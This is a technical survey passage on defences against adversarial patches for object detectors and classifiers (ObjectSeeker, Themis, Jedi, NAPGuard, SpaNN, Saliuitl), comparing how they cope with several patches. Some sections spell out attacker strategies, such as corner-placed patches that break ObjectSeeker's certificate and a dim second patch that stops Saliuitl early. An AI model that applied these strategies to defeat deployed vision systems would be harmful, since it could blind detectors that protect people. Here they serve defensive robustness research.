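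## Object detectors, and one patch per image or per object

An object detector returns many boxes, and an attacker may want any of them to disappear, so it matters whether a defence assumes one patch per image or one per object. One patch on each of several people exceeds the per-image limit but not the per-object limit. Two patches on the same person, such as one on the chest and one on the leg, exceed both.

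### What the test sets contain

Most tests use pictures from INRIA Person, a set of pedestrian photographs, or from VOC and COCO, which have 20 and 80 object classes. The pictures contain no patches until researchers add them, so the number and layout of patches vary between experiments.

Some test sets come with the patches already in place. *NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced one called GAP, along with a defence that trains a detector to find patches. GAP has 9,266 pictures, based on INRIA and COCO, and 25 kinds of patch. According to Byrd Victorica and colleagues, every attack in GAP puts one patch on each of one or more objects, and all the patches in a picture are of the same kind. GAP therefore tests the assumption of one patch per image, but not the assumption of one patch per object. It also has few clean pictures. Its hardest part has 584 attacked pictures and 16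 clean ones, so one false alarm changes the false alarm rate by about six percentage points.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues made their own images with two patches on the same object. Each patch covers 10% of the object's bounding box, and the two lie diagonally opposite each other around its centre. In their single-patch tests, the patch covers 20% of the box and lies at its centre. The diagonal layout is particularly hard for ObjectSeeker, the best-known certified defence for detectors.

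### How ObjectSeeker finds a hidden object

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) defends against hiding attacks, which make a detector miss an object. It divides the picture with evenly spaced lines, by default 30 vertical and 30 horizontal. For each line, it masks one side of the picture at a time and runs an ordinary detector on the other side. This gives 120 masked pictures, and the detector also runs on the original.

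PatchCleanser needs to know the size of the patch to make its masks wide enough. ObjectSeeker does not, because a line that divides the image just beside the patch leaves the whole patch on one side, whatever its size. The other side has no adversarial pixels, so the detector can find the object there if enough of the object is visible.

Running the detector so many times produces many boxes for the same object, some of which cover only part of it. ObjectSeeker compares each box from a masked picture with the boxes from the original, and discards it as a duplicate if more than 60% of its area lies inside an original box with the same label. On a clean picture, this removes nearly all the extra boxes. When a patch has hidden the object, no original box matches, so ObjectSeeker keeps the extra boxes. It then merges each group of heavily overlapping boxes into one.

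This has little effect on clean pictures. On VOC, it lowered the average precision of YOLOR, one of the detectors they tested, from 94.3% to 92.9%. Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct.

### What the certificate requires

An attacker who knows the defence could try to exploit the pruning by creating a false box in the original picture, so that ObjectSeeker discards the good box as a duplicate. The certificate has to rule this out. For an object with true box g, it requires that for every patch region in the threat model, some mask hides the whole patch and the detector finds a box m with the right label in the remaining half, where

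(τ|m| − |m \ g|) / |g| > T.

Here |m| is the area of m, m \ g is the part of m outside the object, τ is the 60% threshold, and T is the share of the object that the final box must cover. A false box can remove m only if it covers more than 60% of m. Subtracting the area of m outside the object from that 60% gives the least area of the object that the false box must cover. The false box would then itself reveal the object. Merging boxes can only increase the area they cover.

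Suppose a person's box is 60 pixels wide and 150 tall, and a 42×42 patch in the middle covers about a fifth of the box. The half above the patch shows the top 54 rows of the person. If the detector draws a 60×54 box there, 60% of that box's area is 1,944 pixels, or 21.6% of the person. The final output is then certain to include a "person" box that covers more than a fifth of this person.

In their main results, Xiang and colleagues set T to zero, so a box that covers any part of the object satisfies the certificate. A single box over the whole picture would also satisfy it. The certificate does not stop an attacker from adding boxes for objects that are not there.

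The defence can run without the patch size, but certifying it requires that size to list the regions to check. Xiang and colleagues point out that nobody can certify a defence against an attacker of unknown or unlimited strength.

### Two patches on the same person

If a person has two patches, the visible half must not include any part of either. For example, an attacker could replace the 42×42 patch with two 30×30 patches of about the same total area, one in the top left corner of the person's box and the other in the bottom right.

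The first patch touches the left and top edges of the person, so a visible left or top half has to end where the person begins and shows none of them. The patch in the bottom right rules out the right and bottom halves in the same way. Moving both patches five pixels in from the edges of the box would leave a visible strip of at most five pixels, which is 8% of the person's width or 3% of the height.

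The table gives the largest share of the person visible without any part of a patch, if there is a line exactly where the defender needs one. In the last column, the defender can hide two halves at once.

| Patches on a 60×150 person | One half hidden | Two halves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One 42×42 patch in the middle | 36% | 36% |
| Two 30×30 patches, side by side at the top | 80% | 80% |
| Two 30×30 patches, in the top left and bottom left corners | 50% | 60% |
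| Two 30×30 patches, in the top left and bottom right corners | 0% | 60% |

The number of patches therefore matters less than their layout. Two patches side by side leave much more of the person visible than one patch in the middle, but an attacker who knows the defence would put them in opposite corners. ObjectSeeker might still find the person if the patches work only together, but the certificate must hold even if each patch works alone.

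### Patches on separate people

Now suppose two people of the same height stand side by side, each with one 42×42 patch in the middle of the body. The half above both patches shows the top 54 rows of each person, as much as when only one of them has a patch, and the half below shows as much of their legs. ObjectSeeker can also use a different masked picture for each person, because it combines the boxes from all the masked pictures.

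In a worse arrangement, a woman without a patch stands on a staircase between two people who each wear one. The patch to her left is higher than her head, and the patch to her right is lower than her feet. The upper left patch rules out the left and top halves, and the lower right patch rules out the right and bottom halves, so no clean half shows any part of her. She loses the guarantee because of other people's patches, even though nobody wears more than one. ObjectSeeker's standard guarantee is therefore for one patch per image, and allowing one patch per object can break it.

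A patch on someone else's jacket may not affect the woman's bounding box, since many such patches are designed to hide only the wearer. But the patch by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, can make a detector miss every object in the picture, so a certificate has to cover such attacks.

### The version for two patches

Xiang and colleagues extend ObjectSeeker to two patches in the same way as PatchCleanser, by applying every pair of masks. In the staircase example, hiding everything left of one line and right of another leaves a vertical band that shows all of the woman. For the person with patches in opposite corners, a horizontal band between the patches shows 60% of the body.

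They tested this with 40 masks, made from ten lines in each direction. The table compares the results for YOLOR on VOC with those for one patch of the same total area. Certified recall is the share of all objects that meet the certificate's conditions. A patch is on the object if it overlaps the object's box, far if it is more than a tenth of the picture away from the object, and close otherwise.

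| Where the attacker may put patches | Certified recall, one 1% patch | Certified recall, two 0.5% patches |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 51.7% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% | 24.6% |
| On the object | 18.0% | 5.1% |

Splitting the patch in two weakens the guarantee only a little when both pieces are far from the object, but removes most of it when the attacker can place patches on the object. Recall was already low with one patch on the object, partly because 9.7% of VOC objects are smaller than the patch and can be completely covered by it.

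The one-patch and two-patch tests are only roughly comparable, because the first used 30 lines in each direction and about 5,000 pictures, while the second used ten lines and 200 pictures. The number of lines may matter most for patches on the object. In a picture 416 pixels wide and high, ten lines are 38 pixels apart. The clean band between the two corner patches is 90 pixels high, but the nearest usable lines may leave only 38 rows of it visible. With 30 lines, at least 70 rows would be visible.

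The two-patch figures are also not quite certificates. A 600×1,000-pixel picture has more than 10¹¹ ways to place two patches, and Xiang and colleagues checked one in 2,500. An object that passed might fail at a placement they skipped, so a full check could lower the figures but not raise them.

Such a check looks feasible, at least for patches allowed anywhere in the picture. Whether a mask hides a patch depends only on which lines the patch lies between. With ten lines in each direction, a patch this small has 441 distinct positions, so there are about 97,000 pairs to check. The detector would not have to run again for each pair, because it has already processed all the masked pictures.

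### Whether the two-patch version is expensive and depends on patch size

Byrd Victorica and colleagues write that the two-patch version "requires expensive computations" and, unlike the standard version, "is not patch-agnostic".

They are right about the computing time. Forty masks form 820 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself. Many pairs hide the same pixels as another pair or hide the whole picture, which leaves 530 useful ones. Xiang and colleagues measured 771 milliseconds per picture for the one-patch version, using ten lines and one graphics card, or about 19 milliseconds per detector run. At that speed, the two-patch version would take about ten seconds. With 30 lines in each direction, there are 4,590 useful pairs, which would take almost a minute and a half.

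The other criticism does not hold under Xiang and colleagues' definition, which calls a defence patch-agnostic if it works without knowing the patch's shape, size or location. The two-patch version still meets this definition because its paired masks come from the same lines as before. Both versions need the patch size to check the certificate, and both fix the number of patches in advance, with the standard version assuming one.

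The amount of computation also stops growing sooner than it does for PatchCleanser, because the visible area is always a rectangle, however many halves the defender hides, and four lines are enough to mark out any rectangle. The table shows the results for ten lines in each direction, with times estimated from the speed measured for one patch.

| Patches allowed for | Different masked pictures | Time per picture on one graphics card |
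|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.8 seconds |
| 2 | 530 | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 2,330 | 44 seconds |
| 4 or more | 4,355 | 82 seconds |

These times are still far too long for use in a car. Limiting the computation also does not help if the attacker scatters so many patches over a person that no clean rectangle shows enough of the body.

### How many patches current benchmarks use

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences under the same conditions. They used 13 attacks on 11 detectors to make 94 kinds of patch, then added each kind to INRIA and COCO pictures to produce a test set of 94,000 images. They describe a patch attack on a detector as one that places "an optimized patch on an object", and most of their comparisons fit this description.

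One experiment uses the T-SEA attack on two detectors and varies the number of patches from one to three. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision for detecting people. NutNet is an empirical defence that uses a generative model to find areas unlike ordinary pictures, and DetectorGuard is an older certified defence that raises an alarm.

| Defence | One patch | Two patches | Three patches |
|---|---|---|---|
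| None | 32.2% | 29.8% | 27.1% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 78.4% | 74.8% | 72.6% |
| NAPGuard | 87.4% | 85.2% | 83.1% |
| NutNet | 87.4% | 84.0% | 82.1% |
| DetectorGuard | 68.5% | 68.3% | not reported |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.2% | 68.9% | not reported |

With three patches, the detector with an empirical defence loses four to six points, about as much as the undefended detector. The extra patches therefore seem to damage the detector a little more without making the defences fail. Results for Faster R-CNN, the other detector, are similar.

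The description of the experiment does not make clear whether the patches are on the same person or on different people, but the results fit several patches per person better. If a picture of several people had only one patch, an undefended detector should still find most of them, and average precision would probably fall sharply as more people got patches. Instead, average precision was already down to 32.2% with one patch, and it fell by only five points as more were added.

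ObjectSeeker's result is hard to interpret for the same reason. It lost only 0.3 points with two patches, although the standard version can lose its guarantee completely when two patches are in opposite corners of a person. The patches may have been in an easier layout, or too weak to work once ObjectSeeker hid part of the picture. These figures also measure accuracy under one attack, not how many people ObjectSeeker could certify.

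Zheng and colleagues did not test the certified defences against three patches. They write that ObjectSeeker's computation grows exponentially with the number of patches because it checks every possible patch location. That describes the certification check, but the deployed defence applies a fixed set of masks. With ten lines in each direction, it would need 2,330 masks for three patches.

The experiment also did not test stronger attacks. It used only T-SEA, and nothing in the set-up suggests that the patches were optimised to work together or placed to exploit a particular defence. Zheng and colleagues found in separate tests that adaptive attacks greatly weakened several empirical defences, but they did not report how the results change with the number of patches.

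Training data could matter as well. SAC, a defence that trains a network to mark the pixels of a patch, reached an average precision of 4.2% against a patch called AdvCloak. It reached 71.3% after Zheng and colleagues retrained it on their larger collection, whose training set did not include AdvCloak. A defence trained only on pictures with one patch per object might have a similar weakness when an object has two. This could apply to NAPGuard, which was trained on GAP, according to the supplement by Zheng (2025).

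## Detecting patches without knowing how many there are

PatchCleanser and ObjectSeeker try masks across the whole image. Most empirical defences instead search for areas that resemble a patch and hide only those. A search can return more than one area, so these defences might handle several patches without fixing the number of patches, K, in advance, depending largely on what they do with the areas they find.

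### Hiding one area at a time

*Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes Themis, a defence for video object detectors. Themis searches the feature map of the network's first layer, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the layer responds to each small area of the picture. Patches tend to produce a dense group of very strong responses. Han and colleagues took the 200 strongest responses in each of 12,000 pictures and grouped them by position. About 86% of the patched pictures had just one group and 97% had at most two, while about 80% of the clean pictures had more than three.

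Themis works in four steps:

1. It marks every cell of the map whose value exceeds 75% of the map's maximum. This 75% is a saliency threshold, a cut-off above which a defence treats part of an image or feature map as suspicious.
2. It slides a window the size of the largest expected patch across the map. A window becomes a candidate if more than 85% of its cells are marked. Windows that overlap by more than 30% count as one candidate.
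3. It hides each candidate separately and runs the model again.
4. If exactly one of the resulting labels differs from all the others, Themis treats the hidden area as a patch and returns that label. Otherwise, it treats the picture as clean and returns the most common label.

The search can find any number of candidates, but the last two steps work only if one of them causes the whole attack. Suppose a picture of a dog has three ordinary areas that qualify as candidates, and an attacker adds patches that make the classifier label it "cat".

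| Attack | Nothing hidden | Patch A hidden | Patch B hidden | Any ordinary area hidden | Themis returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A alone | cat | dog | no patch B | cat | dog |
| A and B, each strong enough alone | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| A and B, which work only together | cat | dog | dog | cat | cat |

When each patch is strong enough alone, the labels never change, so Themis detects no attack. The last row is more surprising because Themis misses the attack even though hiding either patch defeats it. Two labels now differ from the rest instead of one, so Themis treats the picture as clean and returns the majority label. PatchCleanser would have returned "dog" for a pair like this.

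Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested a version of Themis with a simpler rule that raises an alarm if hiding any one candidate changes the output. This version catches patches that work only together, but still misses two strong patches on the same object. It can also catch one patch on each of two people, because hiding either patch makes one person reappear.

The defence can miss small patches even earlier, at the second step. Two equal square patches with the same total area as one 32×32 patch are each about 23 pixels wide, so each fills only about half of a window made for the larger patch. With the default settings, neither would become a candidate. A defender could lower the 85% requirement, but more ordinary areas would then qualify, and each one requires another run of the model.

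Extending Themis to two patches by also hiding pairs of candidates would take fairly little computation. Five candidates form ten pairs, far fewer than the 666 combinations PatchCleanser needs. But the defender would again have to choose K, and the voting rule would have to change.

Themis runs the full search on one frame in ten and uses the apparent motion in the video to estimate where the patch has moved in the frames between. If it misses a second patch in one of these key frames, the patch stays visible for the next nine frames too.

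### Limits of the algorithm and gaps in the tests

Other empirical defences hide all the suspicious areas together, so they don't have this problem. Jedi measures the entropy of each small window of the picture, which is

H = −Σ pᵥ log₂ pᵥ,

where pᵥ is the share of the window's pixels with value v. A window of one flat colour has an entropy of 0, and a window in which 256 values are equally common has an entropy of 8. Patches tend to score high because their pixels vary so much.

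As Byrd Victorica and colleagues describe it, Jedi keeps the windows above a threshold and discards small scattered areas. It then passes the result to an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the shape of a patch from a rough outline, and fills in everything under the reconstructed mask.

This procedure doesn't limit the mask to one region. It could still miss some patches in an attack that uses several small ones, if the filter discards them or the autoencoder has learned to reconstruct only single patches. The published code includes two autoencoders, each meant for different patch attacks, which suggests that the training examples matter.

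PAD looks for areas that are largely unrelated to their surroundings and differ from them in visual quality. It combines the two measures into one map, applies a threshold and uses a general-purpose segmentation model to outline the suspicious areas. According to *Saliuitl* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025), PAD blackens all of these areas, so it can also act on several patches at once.

NAPGuard is an object detector that recognises only patches. It can draw any number of boxes, and Byrd Victorica and colleagues use the highest box score to decide whether to raise an alarm. A second patch therefore gives NAPGuard another chance to detect the attack, although smaller patches may be harder to recognise.

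Byrd Victorica and colleagues write in their introduction that NAPGuard, Jedi and PAD assume one patch per object, "explicitly or implicitly". They later say that these methods can in principle handle several patches on an object, but that their developers did not test this. The later description fits how the algorithms work. Zheng and colleagues have since done some of this testing for NAPGuard, with up to three patches.

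SAC builds the number of patches into its algorithm. After marking suspicious pixels, it completes them into patches of a known size or one of several possible sizes. According to the supplement to *Saliuitl*, the published code has functions for handling several patches, but they require the number of patches to be known.

TVR, by contrast, was made for several patches. It divides the picture into blocks and computes the total variation of each, which is high when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. It then replaces every block whose total variation exceeds

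Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁),

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the blocks lie. TVR applies this rule to each colour channel and uses a generative network to fill in the blocks it removes.

Whether TVR detects patches depends on their total area, not their number. Suppose a clean picture has 64 blocks with Q₁ = 12 and Q₃ = 18, which gives a cut-off of 27. If patches raise eight blocks to 60, the quartiles barely change and TVR removes all eight. If patches raise 20 blocks to 60, they fill more than a quarter of the picture, so Q₃ becomes 60. The cut-off rises to about 130, and TVR removes none of them.

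### Why SpaNN uses twenty thresholds

SpaNN raises an alarm without deciding which areas are patches. Byrd Victorica and colleagues designed it after adding one, two or four patches to each of 3,334 ImageNet pictures. They counted the feature-map cells above a saliency threshold and the areas of the picture with high entropy, repeating this at many thresholds. Whether these counts separated clean pictures from attacked ones depended heavily on the threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold can also design a patch that gives a normal count at that one setting.

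The curve of counts across all thresholds had a clearly different shape for clean and attacked pictures, however many patches there were. SpaNN therefore classifies the curve. It starts by adding up the channels of an early layer, usually the first, each of which responds to a different pattern. This gives a single map M. For each threshold β, SpaNN then makes a binary map B with

B[i, j] = 1 if M[i, j] ≥ β × max(M), and 0 otherwise.

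The default thresholds run from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, which gives 20 binary maps. Cells with the value 1 are called important.

The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then groups adjacent important cells. SpaNN sets the maximum distance to one cell, which excludes diagonal neighbours, and the minimum neighbourhood size to four cells. The scikit-learn implementation counts the cell itself towards the four, so a cluster needs at least one cell with at least three important neighbours. A 3×3 block meets this requirement, but an isolated 2×2 block does not.

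SpaNN records four quantities for each binary map:

- the number of important cells
- the number of clusters
- the average distance between cells in the same cluster, averaged over all clusters
- the standard deviation of that average distance from one cluster to another

The result is four curves with 20 points each. SpaNN rescales each curve to between −1 and 1 and passes all four to a small neural network, which returns a score between 0 and 1. This network has about 417,000 weights, based on its published layer sizes, compared with roughly 25 million in ResNet-50, one of the classifiers SpaNN protects.

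### A feature map with one and two bright areas

To see what these curves detect, suppose the feature map of a clean picture has 5 rows and 12 columns. The four left columns contain 4s, the four middle columns contain 3s, and the four right columns contain 2s.

An attacker adds a patch that raises a 3×3 block near the left edge to 10. In another version, a second patch raises a 3×3 block at the right edge to 10, with a column of 2s between that block and the middle of the map.

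| Picture | Threshold β | Cut-off value | Important cells | Clusters | Mean distance within clusters | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.25 | 1 | 60 | 1 | 4.7 | 0 |
| Clean | 0.50 | 2 | 60 | 1 | 4.7 | 0 |
| Clean | 0.75 | 3 | 40 | 1 | 3.5 | 0 |
| One patch | 0.25 | 2.5 | 40 | 1 | 3.5 | 0 |
| One patch | 0.50 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| One patch | 0.75 | 7.5 | 9 | 1 | 1.6 | 0 |
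| Two patches | 0.25 | 2.5 | 49 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Two patches | 0.50 | 5 | 18 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Two patches | 0.75 | 7.5 | 18 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |

The patch raises the maximum, which raises every cut-off, so most of the ordinary picture falls below the cut-off as β rises from 0.25 to 0.50. In the clean picture, the number of important cells stays at 60 until β = 0.75.

After rescaling, the number of important cells and the mean distance both become 1, 1, −1 for the clean picture and 1, −1, −1 for each attacked picture. These two curves therefore differ between clean and attacked pictures but not between one patch and two.

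The standard deviation does differ between one patch and two, because at the lowest threshold the second patch forms a small cluster next to a large one. The number of clusters stays the same across thresholds in all three pictures, but in real feature maps, which are less tidy, it usually changes. Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained SpaNN only on clean pictures and pictures with one patch, so with more patches it has to recognise curves that are similar but not identical to those in training.

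Counting clusters at a single threshold would be a poor way to detect an attack. By Han and colleagues' measure, an image with four patches far apart could have four clusters of strong responses, but many clean images also have four.

### How much the positions of the cells matter

An experiment in the supplement to *Saliuitl* helps explain why the number of patches makes so little difference. Saliuitl uses the same four curves to detect attacks, and the experiment replaced them with a single curve, the number of important cells. The share of attacked pictures recovered changed by no more than about three percentage points in 15 of 16 scenarios. In the other, with triangular patches on ImageNet, the single-curve version recovered more.

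They also tried the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of each binary map and obtained similar results. For a map of zeros and ones, all four depend only on the share p of important cells. The mean is p, the variance is p(1 − p), the skewness is (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p)), and the kurtosis is 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 3. This version therefore also does not depend on where the cells are.

Most of the information seems to come from the number of important cells, which doesn't indicate where they are. If an attacker splits a patch in half and moves the halves apart, the total number of strongly responding cells stays roughly the same. The two simpler versions can't distinguish the split patch from the whole one, so splitting it should not make them miss it.

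Recovery rates measure detection only indirectly, and all three versions still used clusters later, when choosing which pixels to replace. The argument also assumes that the patches produce unusually strong responses, but DorPatch's pieces blend into the picture, which could make them much harder to detect. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested at most four patches on a classifier, so their results do not show how well either defence would work against 30 such pieces.

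### Why the work does not grow with the number of patches

SpaNN runs the protected model once, which the operator has to do anyway. It then makes one binary map and runs one clustering for each threshold, and finally runs the small network once. It does not search through possible patch positions or combinations of patches, so the default of 20 thresholds requires 20 clusterings whether the picture contains one patch or four. Doubling the number of thresholds roughly doubles SpaNN's work.

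The time each clustering run takes depends mainly on how many cells are important. Clean pictures take slightly longer than attacked ones because their responses are more even, so more cells pass each threshold. Extra patches can add some important cells, but the total cannot exceed the number of cells in the map.

Measuring the distances within a large cluster could still take a long time, because c cells form c(c − 1) / 2 pairs. For a picture 416 pixels wide, the first pooling layer of the detector YOLOv2 gives a map of 208×208 cells. If they all belonged to one cluster, it would have about 936 million pairs. Saliuitl therefore takes a random sample of 1,000 cells from any larger cluster, which leaves at most 499,500 pairs.

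These savings are possible because SpaNN gives no guarantee. A proof would have to cover every position the patches could take, whereas SpaNN only requires curves that usually distinguish attacked pictures from clean ones.

### What SpaNN does not provide

An alarm from SpaNN does not include a corrected label or box. The score also doesn't show where the patches are or how many there are, even though the number of clusters is one of the inputs.

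SpaNN can flag a patch that has not yet fooled the model, because it uses only the feature map. Themis and Jedi can detect an attack only if hiding part of the image changes the model's output. Someone who monitors a building's cameras might want to know that a visitor is wearing an adversarial patch, even if the model still detects the visitor.

Without a certificate, the operator has to rely on tests against attackers who know the defence. These tests are hard to do well because binary maps and clusters change in jumps. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves every binary map as it was, so the score stays the same and the attacker can't tell which way to adjust the patch. An attacker could get around this by replacing the binarisation and clustering steps with smooth approximations, or by using a search that doesn't need gradients. A test that tries neither could make SpaNN look more secure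 than it is.

SpaNN also needs a new detection network for each dataset and protected model, which Byrd Victorica and colleagues call its main limitation. The curves for two sets of photographs were similar when the same detector processed both, but differed more between detectors and classifiers. The defender must choose the thresholds before training and can't change them afterwards.

Retraining is at least quick. For INRIA, it needed only 123 pictures and their attacked versions, and usually fewer than ten passes through the data. Byrd Victorica and colleagues also trained a version without any attacked pictures, using random curves as examples of attacks. It generally detected fewer attacks than the standard version, but the defender does not need the right patches to train it.

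### How Saliuitl recovers the output

Saliuitl adds a recovery stage to SpaNN's method of detection. If the score is below a chosen limit, it returns the model's original output. Otherwise, it goes through the thresholds from highest to lowest and repeats these steps:

1. Find the clusters of important cells at the current threshold. If the detection stage used the same threshold, these clusters are already available.
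2. Mark every pixel that contributes to a cell in one of the clusters.
3. Replace the marked pixels with values estimated from the rest of the picture.
4. Run the model on the repaired picture and update the output if the label has changed or new objects have appeared.

Saliuitl puts all clusters into the same mask, so it doesn't need the number of patches in advance. It covers two equally bright patches at the same threshold, but if one is dimmer, it covers the dimmer one at a lower threshold. In the small feature map above, suppose the left patch has the value 10 and the right one 6. The mask covers only the left patch at thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.65, then both patches at 0.60, in the eighth round.

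The default method for replacing pixels is biharmonic inpainting, which fills a gap with a smooth surface u that satisfies

∂⁴u/∂x⁴ + 2 ∂⁴u/∂x²∂y² + ∂⁴u/∂y⁴ = 0

and matches the brightness and slope of the picture at the edge of the gap. In one dimension, the solution is a cubic curve joined smoothly to the pixels on either side. This removes the patch without adding the sharp edges of a black or grey rectangle, but it can't restore an object's missing details.

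*Saliuitl* also tested an idealised version that put the original pixels back. This version still failed to recover some attacked pictures, so some errors come from the alarm or the choice of pixels, not the inpainting. Filling in with black or the average colour sometimes worked as well as the smooth surface, or better.

### How splitting a patch enlarges the mask

Saliuitl's masks can follow any shape, but they are usually somewhat larger than the patches. With ResNet-50, the layer that Saliuitl examines has one cell for every four pixels along each axis, and each cell depends on an 11×11-pixel area. A patch p pixels wide can therefore affect up to ⌈(p + 10) / 4⌉ cells along each axis. The table shows how large the masks could be on a 224×224-pixel image if all these cells were important and the masks did not overlap.

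| Patches | Width of each patch, pixels | Cells touched across | Width of each mask, pixels | Share of picture replaced, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 32 | 11 | 51 | 5% |
| Two | 23 | 9 | 43 | 7% |
| Four | 16 | 7 | 35 | 10% |
| Thirty | 7 | 5 | 27 | 44% |

In each of the first three rows, the patches cover about 2% of the picture in total. Dividing one patch into four could double the area that Saliuitl replaces, even though the work stays the same. The last row uses about the number and size of pieces that DorPatch can place with a 3% budget, and removing them could require replacing nearly half the picture. In practice, cells that barely touch a patch may respond too weakly to be included, so the masks would often be smaller.

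### When Saliuitl stops

Saliuitl stops once the mask would cover at least half of the picture. For classifiers, it also stops as soon as the label changes. If neither happens, it stops after the last threshold.

With 20 thresholds, the model therefore runs at most 21 times, once on the original picture and once on each repaired version, and inpainting runs at most 20 times. These limits are the same for any number of patches. Most pictures in ordinary use should need only the detection stage, which takes much less time than recovery.

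An attacker could still slow Saliuitl down with a bright pattern that triggers the alarm but does not change the label. Saliuitl would then keep running until the mask covered half the picture or the thresholds ran out. Byrd Victorica and colleagues found that a large enough set of thresholds can make Saliuitl slower than certified defences, so the fixed limit does not guarantee speed.

Stopping at the first new label works well if both patches force the same label. Suppose a bright patch and a dim patch each make the classifier label a dog "cat". Hiding the bright patch leaves the label at "cat", so Saliuitl continues. Once it hides the dim patch too, the label changes to "dog" and recovery stops with the correct label.

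If the dim patch instead forces the label "fox" when it is alone, hiding the bright patch changes the label from "cat" to "fox". Saliuitl accepts the new label and stops before it reaches the dim patch. PatchCleanser's second round guards against a similar trick with a single patch, but Saliuitl does not check whether a new label changes under further masking.

This attack follows from the published algorithm. The adaptive attack in *Saliuitl* would not have revealed it, because that attack used one patch against an object detector. A defender could try to prevent it by continuing through all the thresholds and looking for a label that stays the same over several rounds. That would raise the usual running time after an alarm, but not the maximum.

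False alarms are risky for the same reason. If Saliuitl flags a clean picture of a dog, it hides more and more of the brightest areas until the label changes or half the picture is covered. Any label other than "dog" is wrong. The detection stage keeps most clean pictures out of this process.

For object detectors, Saliuitl adds the new boxes from each round's repaired picture to its existing ones and merges overlapping boxes of the same class. If several people wear patches of different brightness, the detector can find them in different rounds, and all of them remain in the final output. Saliuitl has no early stop that an attacker could exploit, but a false box from any round may also remain.

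## What tests with one, two and four patches found

Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested whether SpaNN depends on the number of patches by comparing it with Themis, Jedi, NAPGuard and ObjectSeeker. They used YOLOv2 to detect objects in INRIA and Pascal VOC images with one or two patches, and ResNet-50 to classify ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images with one, two or four. SpaNN's training data contained only clean images and images with a single patch.

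Each test set had equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures. Detection accuracy is the share of these pictures that a detector sorts correctly, so a detector that guesses or never raises an alarm scores 50%. An accuracy of 64% could mean that a detector catches 28% of attacks with no false alarms, or that it catches every attack but raises false alarms on 72% of clean pictures.

### How the attacks changed with the number of patches

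For the classifier tests, Byrd Victorica and colleagues optimised the patches separately for each picture. They placed a single 32×32-pixel patch at a random position. For two patches, they halved the first patch's area and added another of the same size at the mirrored position. For four, they halved the area of each patch again and added two more. The total area therefore stayed at about 1,024 pixels, while the width of each patch fell from 32 pixels to about 23 and then 16.

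The main text of *SpaNN* reads as if each extra patch adds area, but according to the appendix, the attacked area is fixed. Byrd Victorica and colleagues explain the halving in the supplement to *Saliuitl*, which reports the same success rates for these attacks.

In the detector tests, the two patches also had the same total area as the single patch. But the researchers shrank a finished patch and pasted two identical copies onto the object, without optimising it again for the new size and position.

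The next table shows how often each attack succeeded against the undefended model. An attack on the classifier succeeds if it changes a correct label. An attack on the detector succeeds if at least one object from the clean picture no longer has a box that overlaps its original box by more than half.

| Attack | Pictures | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for each picture | ImageNet | 89.6% | 94.3% | 98.5% |
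| Optimised for each picture | CIFAR-10 | 50.2% | 68.8% | 79.2% |
| "Princess" patch | INRIA | 22.9% | 21.5% | not tested |
| "Princess" patch | Pascal VOC | 28.5% | 26.0% | not tested |
| Patch by Thys and colleagues | INRIA | 80.9% | 51.4% | not tested |
| Patch by Thys and colleagues | Pascal VOC | 73.6% | 59.1% | not tested |

Splitting the patch made the attack stronger against the classifier, even though the total area stayed the same, but weaker against the detector. Byrd Victorica and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the missing optimisation. In another of their attacks, reshaping the ImageNet patches into triangles without optimising them again cut the success rate from 89.6% to 8.9%. An attacker who optimised two patches together for the detector could probably do much better than 51.4%.

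The main detector results use the Princess patch, a natural-looking pattern made with a generative model. Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained SpaNN on the patch by Thys and colleagues, so the Princess patch was not in its training data. But the Princess patch is weak against YOLOv2, whether one copy is used or two.

### Detection accuracy

The table gives detection accuracy for attacks that succeeded against the undefended model. ObjectSeeker works only with object detectors.

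| Pictures | Patches | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 1 | 90.2% | 87.9% | 68.9% | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| INRIA | 2 | 95.1% | 92.6% | 62.3% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| Pascal VOC | 1 | 86.1% | 80.5% | 65.2% | 56.7% | 57.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 2 | 91.2% | 83.5% | 62.3% | 65.1% | 53.3% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 96.7% | 97.7% | 89.1% | 69.8% | – |
| ImageNet | 2 | 96.6% | 63.9% | 83.0% | 75.8% | – |
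| ImageNet | 4 | 97.3% | 57.8% | 80.0% | 88.7% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 98.8% | 95.0% | 90.2% | 75.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 98.8% | 79.6% | 81.0% | 82.8% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 99.8% | 69.2% | 62.0% | 93.4% | – |

As the number of patches increases, SpaNN's accuracy hardly changes on ImageNet and rises on the other three datasets. Themis is the best detector on ImageNet with one patch but the worst with two. Jedi gets worse with more patches on all four datasets, while NAPGuard improves.

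The INRIA results come from few pictures. The Princess patch succeeded on 66 of the 288 test pictures with one copy and on about 60 with two, so none of the changes on INRIA is clearly larger than sampling error. The pattern is probably real, however, because every detector's accuracy moves in the same direction on Pascal VOC, which has more than 1,200 successful attacks for each number of patches. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests are large enough to make sampling error negligible.

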